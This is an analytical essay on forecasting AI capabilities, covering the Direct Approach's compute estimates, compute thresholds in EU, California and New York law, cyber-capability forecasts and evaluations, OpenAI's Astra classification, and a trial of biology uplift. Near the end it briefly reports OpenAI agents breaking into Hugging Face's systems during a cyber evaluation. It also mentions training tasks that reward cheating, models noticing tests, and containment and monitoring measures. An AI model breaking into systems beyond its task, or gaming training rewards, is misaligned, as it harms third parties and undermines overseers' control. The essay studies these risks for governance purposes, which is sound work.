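In *A proposed method for forecasting transformative AI*, the blog post that introduced the approach, Barnett writes that the method will most likely turn out to be useless for forecasting transformative AI, though he hopes it can be a better foundation than existing models. His central estimate for the compute needed was 10^30 to 10^35 FLOP with 2022 algorithms. A reader objected in the comments that E may only be the lowest loss that one kind of network can reach on one kind of text. Barnett agreed that E need not equal the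 entropy of language, since a limited context window, for example, would keep E higher. In that case, even a model with no reducible loss by the formula would produce text that differs from human text.

### Average divergence and decisive errors

A reducible loss of 0.0093 nats per token adds up to 93 nats over a 10,000-token paper. If a human expert always makes the right choice at some step and the model makes it only half the time, that step adds ln 2, or 0.69 nats, to the total. The 93 nats could therefore come from about 135 such steps, with all the other tokens perfect. A model like that would have the required loss but would almost never write a sound paper.

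Whether this matters depends on what the judge notices. If the judge is an expert who spots wrong choices at once, the slowdown for evidence from those choices is close to 1, so the model doesn't have the k-performance that the formula gives it. If the judge misses the errors, the model passes, but passing doesn't imply competence. The argument works best if most of the divergence is in harmless matters such as word choice.

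Sempere (2023), in *Review of Epoch's Scaling transformative autoregressive models*, called the approach elegant but questioned its assumption that a judge's confidence is close to the threshold when the judge stops. A rare but clear error in otherwise nearly perfect output, such as a badly drawn hand in a generated picture, makes the judge's confidence jump far past the threshold.

To see the size of this effect, suppose that a model matches human text except at one token in 100, where it writes something that a person would write only once in a million tokens. Its reducible loss is 0.01 nats, so the formula predicts that an ideal judge will need 175 tokens. But the first such token is enough to identify the text as the model's, so a judge reading that text will stop after 89 tokens on average. Sempere did not expect the assumption to cause much error, and a factor of 2 is small compared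 with the other uncertainties.

### Drift in long outputs

The judge reads text that the model has written by itself, so one odd choice can lead to others, as a wrong step in a protocol does. The loss on human text doesn't measure this effect, so the divergence per token may grow with length. If it starts at 0.01 nats and rises by 0.01 nats every 1,000 tokens, a judge with a slowdown of 53 would have enough evidence after about 3,400 tokens, compared with 9,300 if the divergence stayed constant.

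Barnett and Besiroglu acknowledge that language isn't really stationary and ergodic, since a word can depend on others arbitrarily far back. Sempere was more wary of this assumption than of the one about thresholds, and wondered whether it could hold for texts that contain new scientific discoveries. A reader of Barnett's post similarly objected that an important paper goes beyond all earlier ones, so a model that perfectly imitates the existing literature might only restate what is known.

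Unlike the Go example, these objections could invalidate the upper bound, because drift or a wrong value of E could make the true requirement higher than the figure. A better training method only makes the requirement lower, which is consistent with an upper bound.

### An unmeasured slowdown

Barnett and Besiroglu propose measuring the slowdown with an experiment in which volunteers reveal a text one word at a time and stop when they are 90% sure whether a person or a model wrote it. The volunteers would earn rewards for speed and for being right about 90% of the time. The slowdown is the average number of tokens they need divided by the number the ideal judge needs. Repeating the experiment with several models would show whether the slowdown is constant, which the theory requires.

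Epoch AI polled its staff because it had no reliable data of this kind, and it called the slowdown perhaps the most subjective of its parameters. Barnett also suggests a rougher check. Anyone who thinks Chinchilla can reason coherently over the length of a tweet but not of a short blog post should choose a slowdown of at least 10 but less than 50. This check relies on the reader's impression of a model's reasoning instead of a judge's ability to recognise the model, so it assumes the link between indistinguishability and competence that the theory needs to establish.

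Sempere doubts that people behave like slow versions of the ideal judge. A judge who knew about the slowdown could correct for it by drawing stronger conclusions from each piece of evidence. Sempere suspects that people also sometimes read evidence for a model as evidence for a person. A slow judge can compensate by reading more text, but that may not help a judge who has the wrong idea of how models write.

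### Papers without the research behind them

The theory equates the length of a task with the length of the finished text. But scientific papers, like laboratory protocols, leave out most of the work behind them. If the whole record of the work were ten times as long as the paper, and the model had to be indistinguishable over all of it, the compute requirement would rise by the same factor of 400,000 or more. When Convergence Analysis raised the required k-performance tenfold in Epoch AI's interactive model, the median date for transformative AI moved from 2033 to 2057.

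Barnett answers that a model can't reliably write good papers without doing the work that good papers require. This is convincing for proofs and programs, which a reader can check or run. But in a paper that reports measurements, a model could invent a plausible table of results, and a judge who sees only the text couldn't tell it from a real one. Barnett assumes that the papers aren't fraudulent, though a judge would have to repeat the experiments to know that.

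The choice of text also matters, because the Chinchilla constants come from general internet text, and a model that imitates the average web page perfectly may not write like a virologist. In Epoch AI's *A compute-based framework for thinking about the future of AI*, Barnett suggested adjusting for this, for example by multiplying the compute estimate by 100. He still thought that fewer than about 10^35 FLOP would probably be enough to make a model roughly indistinguishable from a person over more than the length of an average manuscript. Fitting a scaling law to the loss on scientific papers would be a better correction than a fixed multiplier.

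### Turing tests and reinforcement learning

Since 2023, models have passed short tests of indistinguishability. In *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test*, Jones and Bergen (2025) had people hold five-minute text conversations with a person and a model at the same time, then decide which was the person. When the models were prompted to adopt a humanlike persona, judges picked GPT-4.5 as the human 73% of the time and the largest Llama 3.1 model 56% of the time.

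The Llama result fits the theory. The refitted formula gives a model of that size and training compute a k-performance of about 1,200 tokens, while a person typing 40 words a minute for five minutes produces about 270 tokens. But this is a weak test, because judges in a conversation can choose revealing questions, and post-training and the prompt change how a model writes.

The slowdown explains the GPT-4.5 result less well. A judge who reads the evidence correctly but slowly should do no worse than chance (50%). These judges picked the model much more often than the real person, so they must have mistaken some features of its writing for signs of a human author. This supports Sempere's suggestion that judges have an error rate. It also weakens the inference from indistinguishability to competence, since a model can apparently succeed by matching people's expectations of how a human writes.

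Other models have become more capable without becoming harder to recognise. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), a report by the Chinese developer DeepSeek, describes R1-Zero, a model that learned to solve problems through reinforcement learning. Its score on AIME, an American mathematics competition for strong high-school students, rose from about 16% to over 70%, which is above the average for human competitors. Its reasoning was hard to read and mixed languages, so a judge could have identified it quickly. The training rewarded correct answers but did not reward writing as a person would.

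This is consistent with the Direct Approach, because an upper bound on compute allows for models becoming competent with much less. But it means that k-performance can stay low, or even fall, while a model overtakes people at a task. A more direct measure of competence is the length of the tasks a model completes, measured by how long they take a person. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025) reports that within the Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5 families, the logarithm of this length rises roughly linearly with the logarithm of training compute. The Direct Approach predicts a relation of the same form for k-performance, so this result gives some support for its general shape, though not for using human resemblance as the measure.

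### What a regulator could do with the bound

An upper bound gives an amount of compute that should be enough for a capability if the assumptions hold, but a regulator who wants a warning needs to know the smallest amount that could be enough. Epoch AI turns the bound into an estimate by moving every value closer to 10^25 FLOP, so that a bound of 10^32 becomes an estimate of 10^30. It considers the bound unlikely to be more than a few orders of magnitude too high as long as models like today's remain the dominant approach. The size of the adjustment is a judgement that the derivation does not support.

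For a laboratory protocol of 2,000 tokens, the refitted constants and a slowdown of 53 give a bound of 5 × 10^26 FLOP. A model trained with 10^26 FLOP might still be able to write a working protocol, because reinforcement learning or extra biology text might provide the ability with less compute. Training with 10^27 FLOP wouldn't guarantee that ability, because a protocol can look right to an expert and still fail in the laboratory. The bound would also be the same for a 2,000-token baseball report, unless the developer fitted a separate scaling law to each kind of text.

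## What compute thresholds in law assume about capability

Lawmakers in Europe, California and New York attach duties to AI models trained with more than a set amount of compute. They can use the threshold as a filter to select models for closer testing, or as a prediction that a particular danger begins at that scale. The filter works only if capability rises roughly with compute, but predicting a danger requires a theory of when models acquire the dangerous skill.

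### The three thresholds

The EU AI Act has the lowest threshold. It imposes extra duties on developers of models with "systemic risk", which usually means models with high-impact capabilities. *Article 51* (European Commission, as amended to July 2026) presumes that a model has such capabilities if its training took more than 10^25 FLOP in total. Developers can contest the presumption (Technology's Legal Edge, *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models*, 2025). The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold as having systemic risk if its capabilities or impact are equivalent.

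Developers reserve computers for large runs well in advance, so the EU law can apply before training ends. A recital to the Act, which the law firm Hannes Snellman reproduces, gives them two weeks to notify the EU's AI Office once they know a model will pass the threshold. According to CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, they must then evaluate the model, assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents, and keep the model secure.

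California's threshold is 10^26 operations, which includes fine-tuning and reinforcement learning as well as the original run, according to the statute's text in AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025). A company becomes a "frontier developer" when it starts a run that it intends to take past the threshold. If it also had revenue above $500 million in the previous year, it must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks and, by the time it releases a model, summaries of its risk assessments. It must also send the state summaries of any assessments of the risks from using its models internally, by default every three months.

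New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. The original version covered models that used more than 10^26 operations and cost over $100 million, but an amendment adopted California's definition (Cooley, *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover*, 2026). Under the amended text, a large developer cannot develop a frontier model in the state without filing a disclosure statement (New York State Senate, *S. 8828*). The statement covers the company's names, addresses, owners and contacts, but does not have to describe what the model may be able to do.

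| | EU AI Act | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Threshold | 10^25 FLOP | 10^26 operations | 10^26 operations |
| Earliest duty | Notify the AI Office within two weeks of knowing that a model will pass the threshold | Large developers publish a safety framework | Large developers file a disclosure statement before development |
| Duty at release | Complete a full risk assessment beforehand, for developers that follow the EU's Code of Practice | Publish a transparency report | Publish a transparency report |
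| Who can change the number | The Commission, by delegated act | The Legislature, with yearly advice from the Department of Technology | The Legislature, with yearly advice from a state office from 2028 |

Keith (2026) reports in *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* that the United States still had no comprehensive federal AI law at the start of December 2026. The FRONTIER Act, a bill in Congress, also uses a threshold of 10^26 operations, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026).

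### Why these numbers are filters

California's law leaves large developers to define which capabilities would make a model dangerous, and its threshold of 10^26 operations only determines which companies must do this. The EU's presumption looks more like a prediction, but only that a model is about as capable as the most advanced ones. It doesn't cover specific capabilities, such as helping someone make a pathogen.

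The thresholds would be very hard to defend as predictions. With the refitted Chinchilla constants, a compute-optimal model has a reducible loss of about 0.09 nats at 10^25 FLOP and 0.06 nats at 10^26, and no theory identifies either value as the start of a particular danger. In the quantization model, the tenfold increase in compute between the two thresholds lets a model learn skills that are only about three times rarer. Nobody can measure the frequency of an unlearned skill that precisely, and a tenfold error in the frequency leads to a hundredfold error in the predicted compute.

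The evidence for using a compute threshold as a filter is better, at least for general ability. Zhang and colleagues found that the best general ability available rose clearly with compute, though a model family's particular strengths did not. Individual models can still rank far from where their compute would place them, as BLOOM and Phi-2 did. Some errors like these are acceptable in a filter, but how many depends on what happens to the models it misses.

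### The dispute over compute thresholds

Heim (2024), in *Training Compute Thresholds*, defends compute thresholds as a trigger for further evaluation, not as the sole basis for deciding which rules apply to a model. In a later version of the paper, Heim and Leonie Koessler argue that training compute is the most suitable measure currently available for this purpose because it correlates with capability and risk, developers can calculate it before or early in training, and outsiders can check it. They accept that it is an imperfect proxy for risk and say regulators should choose safeguards based on test results instead.

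This defence is weaker for California and New York, where the laws provide no further check on a model that falls below the threshold. Neither law lets an official designate a smaller model as dangerous, whereas the European Commission can do so in the EU. California's legislators evidently saw the problem, because the statute includes a finding that models behind the frontier may pose significant catastrophic risk in the future and that further legislation may then be necessary.

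Suppose 10 models are above a threshold and 60% of them have a dangerous skill, while 100 models are below it and only 2% have the skill. Testing only the models above the threshold finds six of the eight dangerous ones. If the number of models below the threshold grows to 1,000 and the percentages stay the same, the same testing finds only six of 26, even though compute predicts whether any one model has the skill as well as it did before.

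In *On the Limits of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* (2024), machine-learning researcher Sara Hooker argues that the current thresholds are shortsighted and likely to fail. She contends that the relationship between compute and risk is highly uncertain and changes quickly, and that policymakers overestimate how well anyone can predict which abilities will appear at which scale. The failed forecasts of benchmark scores described earlier support her last point.

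A defender of the filter can agree with Hooker about prediction but argue that regulators have no better measure to use before training. Benchmark scores don't exist until there is a model to test, and developers can raise them by training on similar questions. Hooker suggests moving the thresholds as the field changes and combining compute with other measures. Moving thresholds would keep the filter up to date, but if the law covered, say, the top tenth of each year's models, a developer couldn't be sure before a run whether it would apply. SB 53 directs the Department of Technology to aim for definitions that developers can apply early and outsiders can verify, and a fixed compute threshold does well on both counts.

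A compute threshold therefore seems justified for deciding which models to test first, but not for leaving all the others untested. This limitation matters more as developers find ways to improve models with little additional training compute.

### Capability gained after pretraining

Reinforcement learning is the clearest case of a large capability gain from little additional compute. It raised the score of DeepSeek's R1-Zero on the AIME mathematics competition from about 16% to over 70%. The base model, DeepSeek-V3, uses 37 billion parameters for each token and was trained on 14.8 trillion tokens, so by the rule C = 6ND its pretraining took about 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP, a third of the EU threshold and a thirtieth of the American ones. By DeepSeek's figures, the reinforcement learning took only about 4% as many GPU-hours as the pretraining.

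California and New York count the compute used for reinforcement learning, but when a small amount produces such a large gain, adding it to the total hardly changes which models the law covers. Pretraining loss doesn't reflect the gain either, because developers measure that loss before reinforcement learning.

Computation used to answer questions can raise capability further. When DeepSeek took the most common of many answers instead of a single one, R1-Zero's AIME score rose to about 87% with no further training. Writing 100 answers of 10,000 tokens each with a model of this size takes roughly 7 × 10^16 FLOP, at two operations per parameter per token. That is less than a forty-millionth of the pretraining compute, and none of the three thresholds includes it. The thresholds also exclude tools, although a search tool could restore some of the knowledge that a developer had filtered out of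 the training text.

A developer can also transfer ability to a smaller model by distillation, training it on a stronger model's outputs. DeepSeek fine-tuned a 7-billion-parameter model from another family on R1's solutions, and the fine-tuned model scored 55.5% on AIME. Even with 20 trillion tokens, pretraining a model of that size would take only 8.4 × 10^23 FLOP.

The laws treat distillation differently. The EU guidelines count the original model's compute as well as the compute used for distillation in the test for whether a smaller variant is a general-purpose model, according to Technology's Legal Edge. New York's original law expressly covered models distilled from frontier models if the compute cost more than $5 million, according to the legal news site JD Supra. The amended law has no such clause, and neither does California's. Adding the teacher model's compute would not have put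 DeepSeek's small model over any of the three thresholds, because the teacher was also below them.

Better data and training methods have a similar effect over time. They are part of the reason the best mathematics scores for a given amount of compute rose in Zhang and colleagues' data.

### Should the threshold go up or down?

The European Commission says the AI Act's threshold of 10^25 FLOP is meant to capture the most advanced models. The Commission's *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024) estimated that training a model at the threshold cost tens of millions of euros, and noted that the Commission could update the threshold as the state of the art evolved. The experts who led the drafting of the *Safety & Security Chapter* of the EU's Code of Practice think the threshold will soon be too low. In a statement the Commission published with the chapter, they explain that they wrote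 it for about 5 to 15 companies, but that estimates suggest hundreds of models will pass the threshold within a few years. The options they recommend include updating the threshold and considering measures other than compute.

Raising the threshold makes sense if the aim is to follow the frontier, but better methods are a reason to lower it if the aim is to catch a particular dangerous capability. If better methods cut the compute needed for a capability by a factor of three each year, a capability that takes 10^26 FLOP today would take 10^25 in just over two years. A regulator who had raised the threshold in the meantime would no longer be testing the smallest models that could have it.

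The EU rule refers to the "state of the art", which covers both larger training runs and more efficient algorithms. California's rule is clearer because it asks the Department of Technology for a definition that applies to models at the frontier. Such a definition could exempt a model whose abilities would have attracted scrutiny a few years earlier. This exemption would be sensible if experience had shown those abilities to be harmless, which regulators can learn only by testing models.

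### Testing as compute increases

Some developers have used compute in their own policies to decide when to test a model again. The first version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2023) required tests for dangerous capabilities after every fourfold increase in effective compute, as well as every three months. In its *Frontier Safety Framework* (2024), Google DeepMind initially aimed to test after every sixfold increase in effective compute and after every three months of fine-tuning progress. Effective compute counts improvements in training methods as extra compute, so it covers some of what a legal threshold misses.

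The interval between tests still depends on an assumption about how suddenly skills appear. On Ruan and colleagues' curve for Llama-2 models, a model that scores 10% on two-digit multiplication would score about 30% with four times the compute. On three-digit subtraction, the same increase would take the score from 10% to 77%, and a sixfold increase would take it to 90%. A company that tests at these intervals could get ample warning of multiplication and almost none of subtraction, and it could not tell in advance which skill would appear more suddenly.

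AI developers' safety policies define danger in terms of capability. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, a survey by an organisation that evaluates AI models, found that every policy it studied set capability thresholds, such as the ability to help develop biological weapons, and prescribed safeguards for models approaching them. In 2026, developers recognised dangerous levels of capability mainly by testing models, not by counting FLOP.

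The EU's Code of Practice is one voluntary way for developers to comply with the AI Act, and it combines testing with forecasting. Signatories agree to run lighter tests at suitable points throughout a model's life. They can set these points by training compute, inference compute (the computation used for answering), time or the tools available to the model. They also define tiers of systemic risk, and for each risk they must estimate when they will have a model that exceeds the highest tier any of their models has reached.

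The estimate can be a range of dates or a probability distribution, and the developer must explain its assumptions and uncertainties. It must have the estimate ready within four weeks of notifying the Commission, which may be before the new model has finished training. To derive the estimate from scaling laws, a developer would need to forecast its future compute, the capability that compute will produce, and the gains from better methods. But the Code doesn't require any particular method. It allows developers to draw on surveys and on forecasts pooled with other companies, so a company could meet the duty by asking its own staff when they expect the next tier.

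## Whether cyber and biological capabilities were foreseen

Companies that must estimate when their models will reach the next risk tier can learn from how earlier forecasts turned out. Cyber capability is the best case to study because researchers published numerical forecasts in early 2025 and others have since tested much stronger models. In biology, the best evidence is about whether models that score well on tests also give people practical help.

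### From a release date to a hacking score

In *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities* (2025), Pimpale, Højmark and colleagues predicted how well the best models would do as agents on three tests. Cybench has cybersecurity exercises, SWE-bench Verified has bugs from real software, and RE-Bench has engineering problems from machine-learning research.

Their method has two steps, like the forecasts from loss, but it starts from a calendar date and replaces loss with Elo ratings from the website Chatbot Arena. Users there choose which of two models' answers they prefer, and the site calculates the ratings from these choices, as is done for chess players from game results. The best models' ratings had risen almost in a straight line over time. The team extended that line to a future date and used a sigmoid to convert the rating into a test score.

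They chose this method after comparing six methods on 38 models and six older benchmarks, each time fitting to earlier models and predicting later ones. Predicting Elo from release date, and then the score from Elo, gave a typical error of 9.5 percentage points for the best models. Replacing Elo with the first principal component of the models' scores, the measure of general ability that Ruan and colleagues use, reduced the error to 8.2 points. The three methods that started from training compute had errors of 10.5 to 19.7 points. Release date probably predicts better than compute because it also reflects improvements in training methods. Release dates are public, whereas most leading developers no longer publish their training compute.

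The team made two forecasts for each of the first two tests, one for a simple set-up with a few basic tools and one for the best publicly known set-up. The choice of set-up can make a large difference. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, for example, solved about 33% of SWE-bench Verified with the simple set-up and 62% with the best one.

| Test | Forecast for January 2026, simple set-up | Forecast for January 2026, best set-up | Date of reaching 90%, best set-up | 95% interval for that date |
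|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cybench | 55% | 66% | December 2026 | April 2026 to April 2029 |
| SWE-bench Verified | 54% | 87% | March 2026 | October 2025 to September 2027 |

The Cybench figures for the best set-up imply that the odds of solving an exercise double roughly every five months. But the interval for reaching 90% spans three years, too wide to help a developer plan safeguards for a particular model. Pimpale and colleagues also had little evidence about long-range accuracy, because some of their test periods lasted only two months. They warned that the forecasts might be too low, since nearly all their data came from before developers began training models to reason at length before answering.

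### Faster than the trend

The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) later tested much stronger models on its own cyber tasks. The results show how quickly ability grew, but they can't show whether the Cybench forecast of 66% was right, because the tasks and set-up differ. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, from May 2026, reports the length of task that a model completes 80% of the time, measured by how long the task takes human experts. AISI timed experts on over a third of the tasks and relied on expert estimates for the rest. It limited each model to 2.5 million tokens per task so that results would be comparable over time.

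In November 2025, AISI estimated that this length was doubling every 8 months. By February 2026, its estimate was 4.7 months. Over two years, the tasks would become 8 times as long at the first rate and 34 times as long at the second. Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 then substantially exceeded both trends. AISI could not tell whether these models were an exception or the start of a faster trend.

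Claude Sonnet 4.5, which Anthropic released in September 2025, could handle tasks that take experts about 16 minutes. Going from 16 minutes to 8 hours takes almost five doublings, or about 39 months at the earlier rate and 23 at the later one. But by May 2026, eight months after that release, Mythos Preview was solving all six of AISI's tasks longer than 8 hours on every attempt. The comparison is rough, because there were only six tasks and AISI had timed experts on only some of them. Even so, the timings would have to be very wrong to explain the gap.

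Anyone planning from these trends would have expected long tasks to remain out of reach for longer than they did. AISI describes the fitted curve as neither a forecast nor a fixed law. It also checked whether the 4.7-month figure depended on any single model, and found that leaving one out gave results between 4.1 and 5.0 months. This check shows how well the data determine the past rate, but not whether the next model will follow it.

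### A 32-step attack

AISI also built two cyber ranges, simulated company networks in which a model must carry out a long attack. One has 32 steps. In April 2026, Mythos Preview became the first model to complete it, according to Computing's *Claude Mythos Preview shows “unprecedented” attack capability, warns AI Safety Institute*. A newer version of Mythos Preview then completed it in 6 of 10 attempts and solved the second range, which no model had solved before, in 3 of 10. GPT-5.5 completed the 32-step range in 3 of 10 attempts.

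The first completion of a multi-step task can look more sudden than the progress behind it, as with other all-or-nothing scores. Suppose every step has the same chance of success and an attempt ends at the first failure.

| Chance of success per step | Average steps completed | Chance of completing all 32 |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 9 | 3% |
| 95% | 15 | 19% |
| 98.4% | 25 | 60% |

A model with a 90% chance of completing each step would probably fail all ten attempts, but it would complete nine steps on average, which would already show considerable progress. AISI reports the average number of steps, which a forecaster could extrapolate. Such a forecast is harder because performance depends on how many tokens the model may use and can change between versions of the same model, as it did with Mythos Preview. AISI found that performance would probably keep improving beyond the 100-million-token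 limit in its tests.

These networks were small and undefended, and the model started with access to them. AISI notes that its results don't show how well models would do against defended real-world systems. OpenAI's highest danger level for cyber ability concerns performance against such systems.

### When OpenAI recognised Astra's level

OpenAI had defined that level well in advance. *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) distinguishes "High" capability, which could make existing ways of causing severe harm easier, from "Critical" capability, which could create new ones. In cybersecurity, a model is Critical if it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without human help, or plan and carry out new kinds of attack on such systems given only a general goal. A High model needs adequate safeguards before release, but a Critical one also needs them during development.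 It therefore matters whether a developer knows before training that a model will be Critical.

The closest thing to an earlier public warning came in December 2025 and concerned the lower level, High. Coulton (2025) reported in the Bloomberg notice *OpenAI* that the company was planning as though its new models could reach that level. OpenAI first treated a model as High in cybersecurity in February 2026.

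Six months later, on 7 August, OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) announced that the company could not rule out Critical capability in Astra, a model still in development. OpenAI had reached this conclusion the night before, based on expert assessments and tests run over the previous few days. It then paused work on Astra that did not meet stricter security controls, so some of the model's development had taken place under weaker ones.

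On 1 September, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) confirmed that Astra was Critical. The model had scored 100% on a test of writing attacks that use known flaws. Because the answers might have been in its training data, OpenAI built a new test from 20 serious flaws made public more recently. Astra did much better on it than the previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol. In expert-led assessments, Astra also found previously unknown flaws in a well-protected browser and operating system and turned them into working attacks.

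OpenAI therefore recognised the level by testing Astra during development, before its release. None of its announcements about Astra's level mentions a forecast made before training. One can reasonably argue that OpenAI did not need a forecast to limit criminal misuse of a released model, since it found the capability in time to restrict who could use it. This argument is weaker for the risk from the model's own actions during training. OpenAI takes that risk seriously because in July 2026 some of its agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a cyber evaluation. Astra was not involved.

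After that incident, OpenAI paused reinforcement learning on its latest models for two weeks. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) explains that the company also held back its largest planned run, for future versions of Astra, while it did smaller-scale training and evaluations. The large run restarted on 28 August. OpenAI says it wanted to assess the models' behaviour, check its safeguards and gather evidence of alignment, meaning that the models act as intended. It does not give forecasting capability as a purpose, although a developer would forecast capability by testing small runs before a large one.

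### Safety cases without a forecast

A month later, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* proposed requiring developers to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement-learning run. Ideally this would be a safety case, an argument from evidence that the risk is acceptable, as used in aviation and nuclear power. OpenAI conceded that such arguments are hard to make rigorous for AI, because each new level of capability brings "emergent complexity".

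According to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*, the guidelines cover alignment training, containment and monitoring. Developers should clean up training tasks that reward cheating, track whether models recognise that they are in a test, and keep tamper-proof records of agents' activity. They should also look for weaknesses in the model's containment by having versions of the model from the run attack it. All these measures deal with the model as it is, and none requires the developer to predict what it will be able to do at the end of the run.

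By November, OpenAI had introduced safety cases and required a safety review before a model moved from research to internal use, and another before release, according to its *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026). Such reviews make long-range forecasts less important, because the developer only has to be confident about the next stage. But the developer is still implicitly forecasting that the model won't become much more dangerous before the next review. The two versions of Mythos Preview show that a model can gain an important ability within a single stage of development.

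### Novices in a laboratory

In cyber tests the model carries out the attack itself, so its score is fairly direct evidence of what it can do. In biology a person has to do the laboratory work, and Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) tested how much models help with it in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*. By then, leading models were outperforming experts on written tests of biological knowledge, protocol development and troubleshooting.

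The team recruited 153 people with little laboratory experience and randomly assigned them to two groups. One group could use the internet without language models, while the other could also use the best models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the safety classifiers off. Over eight weeks in the summer of 2025, the participants attempted five tasks that together resemble the process of making a virus from its genetic sequence. They had to work out the methods and choose the materials themselves.

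| Result | Internet only | With language models |
|---|---|---|
| Completed all three core tasks | 5 of 76 (6.6%) | 4 of 77 (5.2%) |
| Completed the cell culture task | 55.3% | 68.8% |

Neither difference was statistically significant. In a later analysis that pooled all five tasks, the team estimated that models made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62. Participants with models also got further through the procedures, with a higher share reaching 21 of the 22 steps the team tracked.

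With so few completions, the trial couldn't rule out a substantial benefit. Even if ten people with models had completed the core tasks, twice as many as in the internet group, a difference at least that large would arise by chance about one time in seven. But the results count against the idea that models with expert-level scores can turn novices into capable laboratory workers.

The chat records suggest some reasons. The models gave participants useful step-by-step instructions for cell culture, but often suggested the wrong sequences and materials for a task that required analysing genetic sequences. Both groups rated YouTube as their most helpful resource. Participants who used the models more did not do significantly better at cell culture.

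A forecaster who correctly predicted the models' scores on biology tests could therefore have greatly overestimated how much the models would help. Such a forecaster could now underestimate their help, because models have improved a great deal since mid-2025 and people have had more practice using them. Hong and colleagues call for new trials in physical laboratories as models and people's experience with them change.

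### What a cyber forecast would have required

OpenAI has since released figures that show how well pretraining loss could have forecast cyber ability. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, Pachocki (2026), OpenAI's chief scientist, proposes that developers use pretraining loss to compare their models and set shared safety standards. According to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI reveals internal pretraining metrics, wants an AI speed limit*, the figures give the loss of OpenAI's models on a fixed sample of company code that they had not trained on. The loss was about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 and 0.91 for GPT-4. OpenAI saw major new abilities in cybersecurity and mathematics when the loss was below 0.80.

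If OpenAI's internal forecasts of loss were nearly as good as the best published ones, it could have known before a run that the model's loss would fall below 0.80. But it could not have known that this would bring a jump in cyber ability. The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Calls For Common AI Safety Limits* reports Pachocki's acknowledgment that it was not obvious in advance which abilities would appear at which loss. He expects more new abilities between 0.70 and 0.68, but he doesn't know what they will be and thinks OpenAI may not be testing for them. Since this prediction doesn't name an ability, almost any advance would confirm it.

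Pachocki suggests that developers agree not to go below a certain loss until they can monitor models well enough. Such a limit requires forecasting only loss, which developers can do. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, quotes a METR employee who considers loss a much better basis for a limit than compute, because developers keep finding ways to get more from the same compute. However, the limit would miss abilities gained after pretraining, and losses are hard to compare between companies.

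The other theories would have needed different inputs to forecast Astra's ability to attack well-protected systems.

| Approach | What a forecaster needed | Was it available before training? |
|---|---|---|
| Exponents from the structure of data | How much each pattern in the data contributes to the skill | No |
| Quantization model | How often text calls for the last necessary skill, and how many examples it takes to learn | No |
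| Toy-task models | Which skills depend on which, and a training run on one of equal difficulty | No |
| Skill-graph theory | The component skills, and a reason to think this combination isn't an exception | Some component skills, but no such reason |
| Two-step forecasts | Scores above zero from weaker models on the same test | For exercises, but not for the final test |
| Domain loss | A forecast of loss on code, and a curve from that loss to cyber ability | Probably the loss, but not the curve |
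| Observational scaling laws | Astra's scores on general tests | No, except as estimates from earlier models |
| Distinguishability argument | The length of the task, loss on experts' work, and how slowly a human judge notices evidence | No |
| Extrapolation from release dates | A planned release date and the ratings and scores of earlier models | Yes, for exercises |

Two-step forecasts were difficult partly because OpenAI's newer test could not have existed long before OpenAI assessed Astra. The test uses flaws that became public between June and August 2026. A forecaster could have used older flaws, but the models might then have scored well because they had read about those flaws. The expert assessments are even harder to forecast, because nobody knows beforehand which undiscovered flaws a system contains or how hard they are to find.

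The quantization and toy-task approaches may suit reinforcement learning better than text. The developer chooses the model's exercises and can count how many involve cybersecurity, as experimenters count examples of each parity task. The developer could then train small models on different numbers of exercises and measure how quickly they learn. But the models would first have to solve some of the exercises, and the developer would have to assume that skill at exercises carries over to well-protected systems.

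The extrapolation from release dates, which doesn't use loss, was the only method whose inputs were all available in time. Pimpale and colleagues used it to publish a Cybench forecast eighteen months before OpenAI classified Astra. But OpenAI could not have determined from a 90% score on Cybench whether Astra could break into a well-protected browser.
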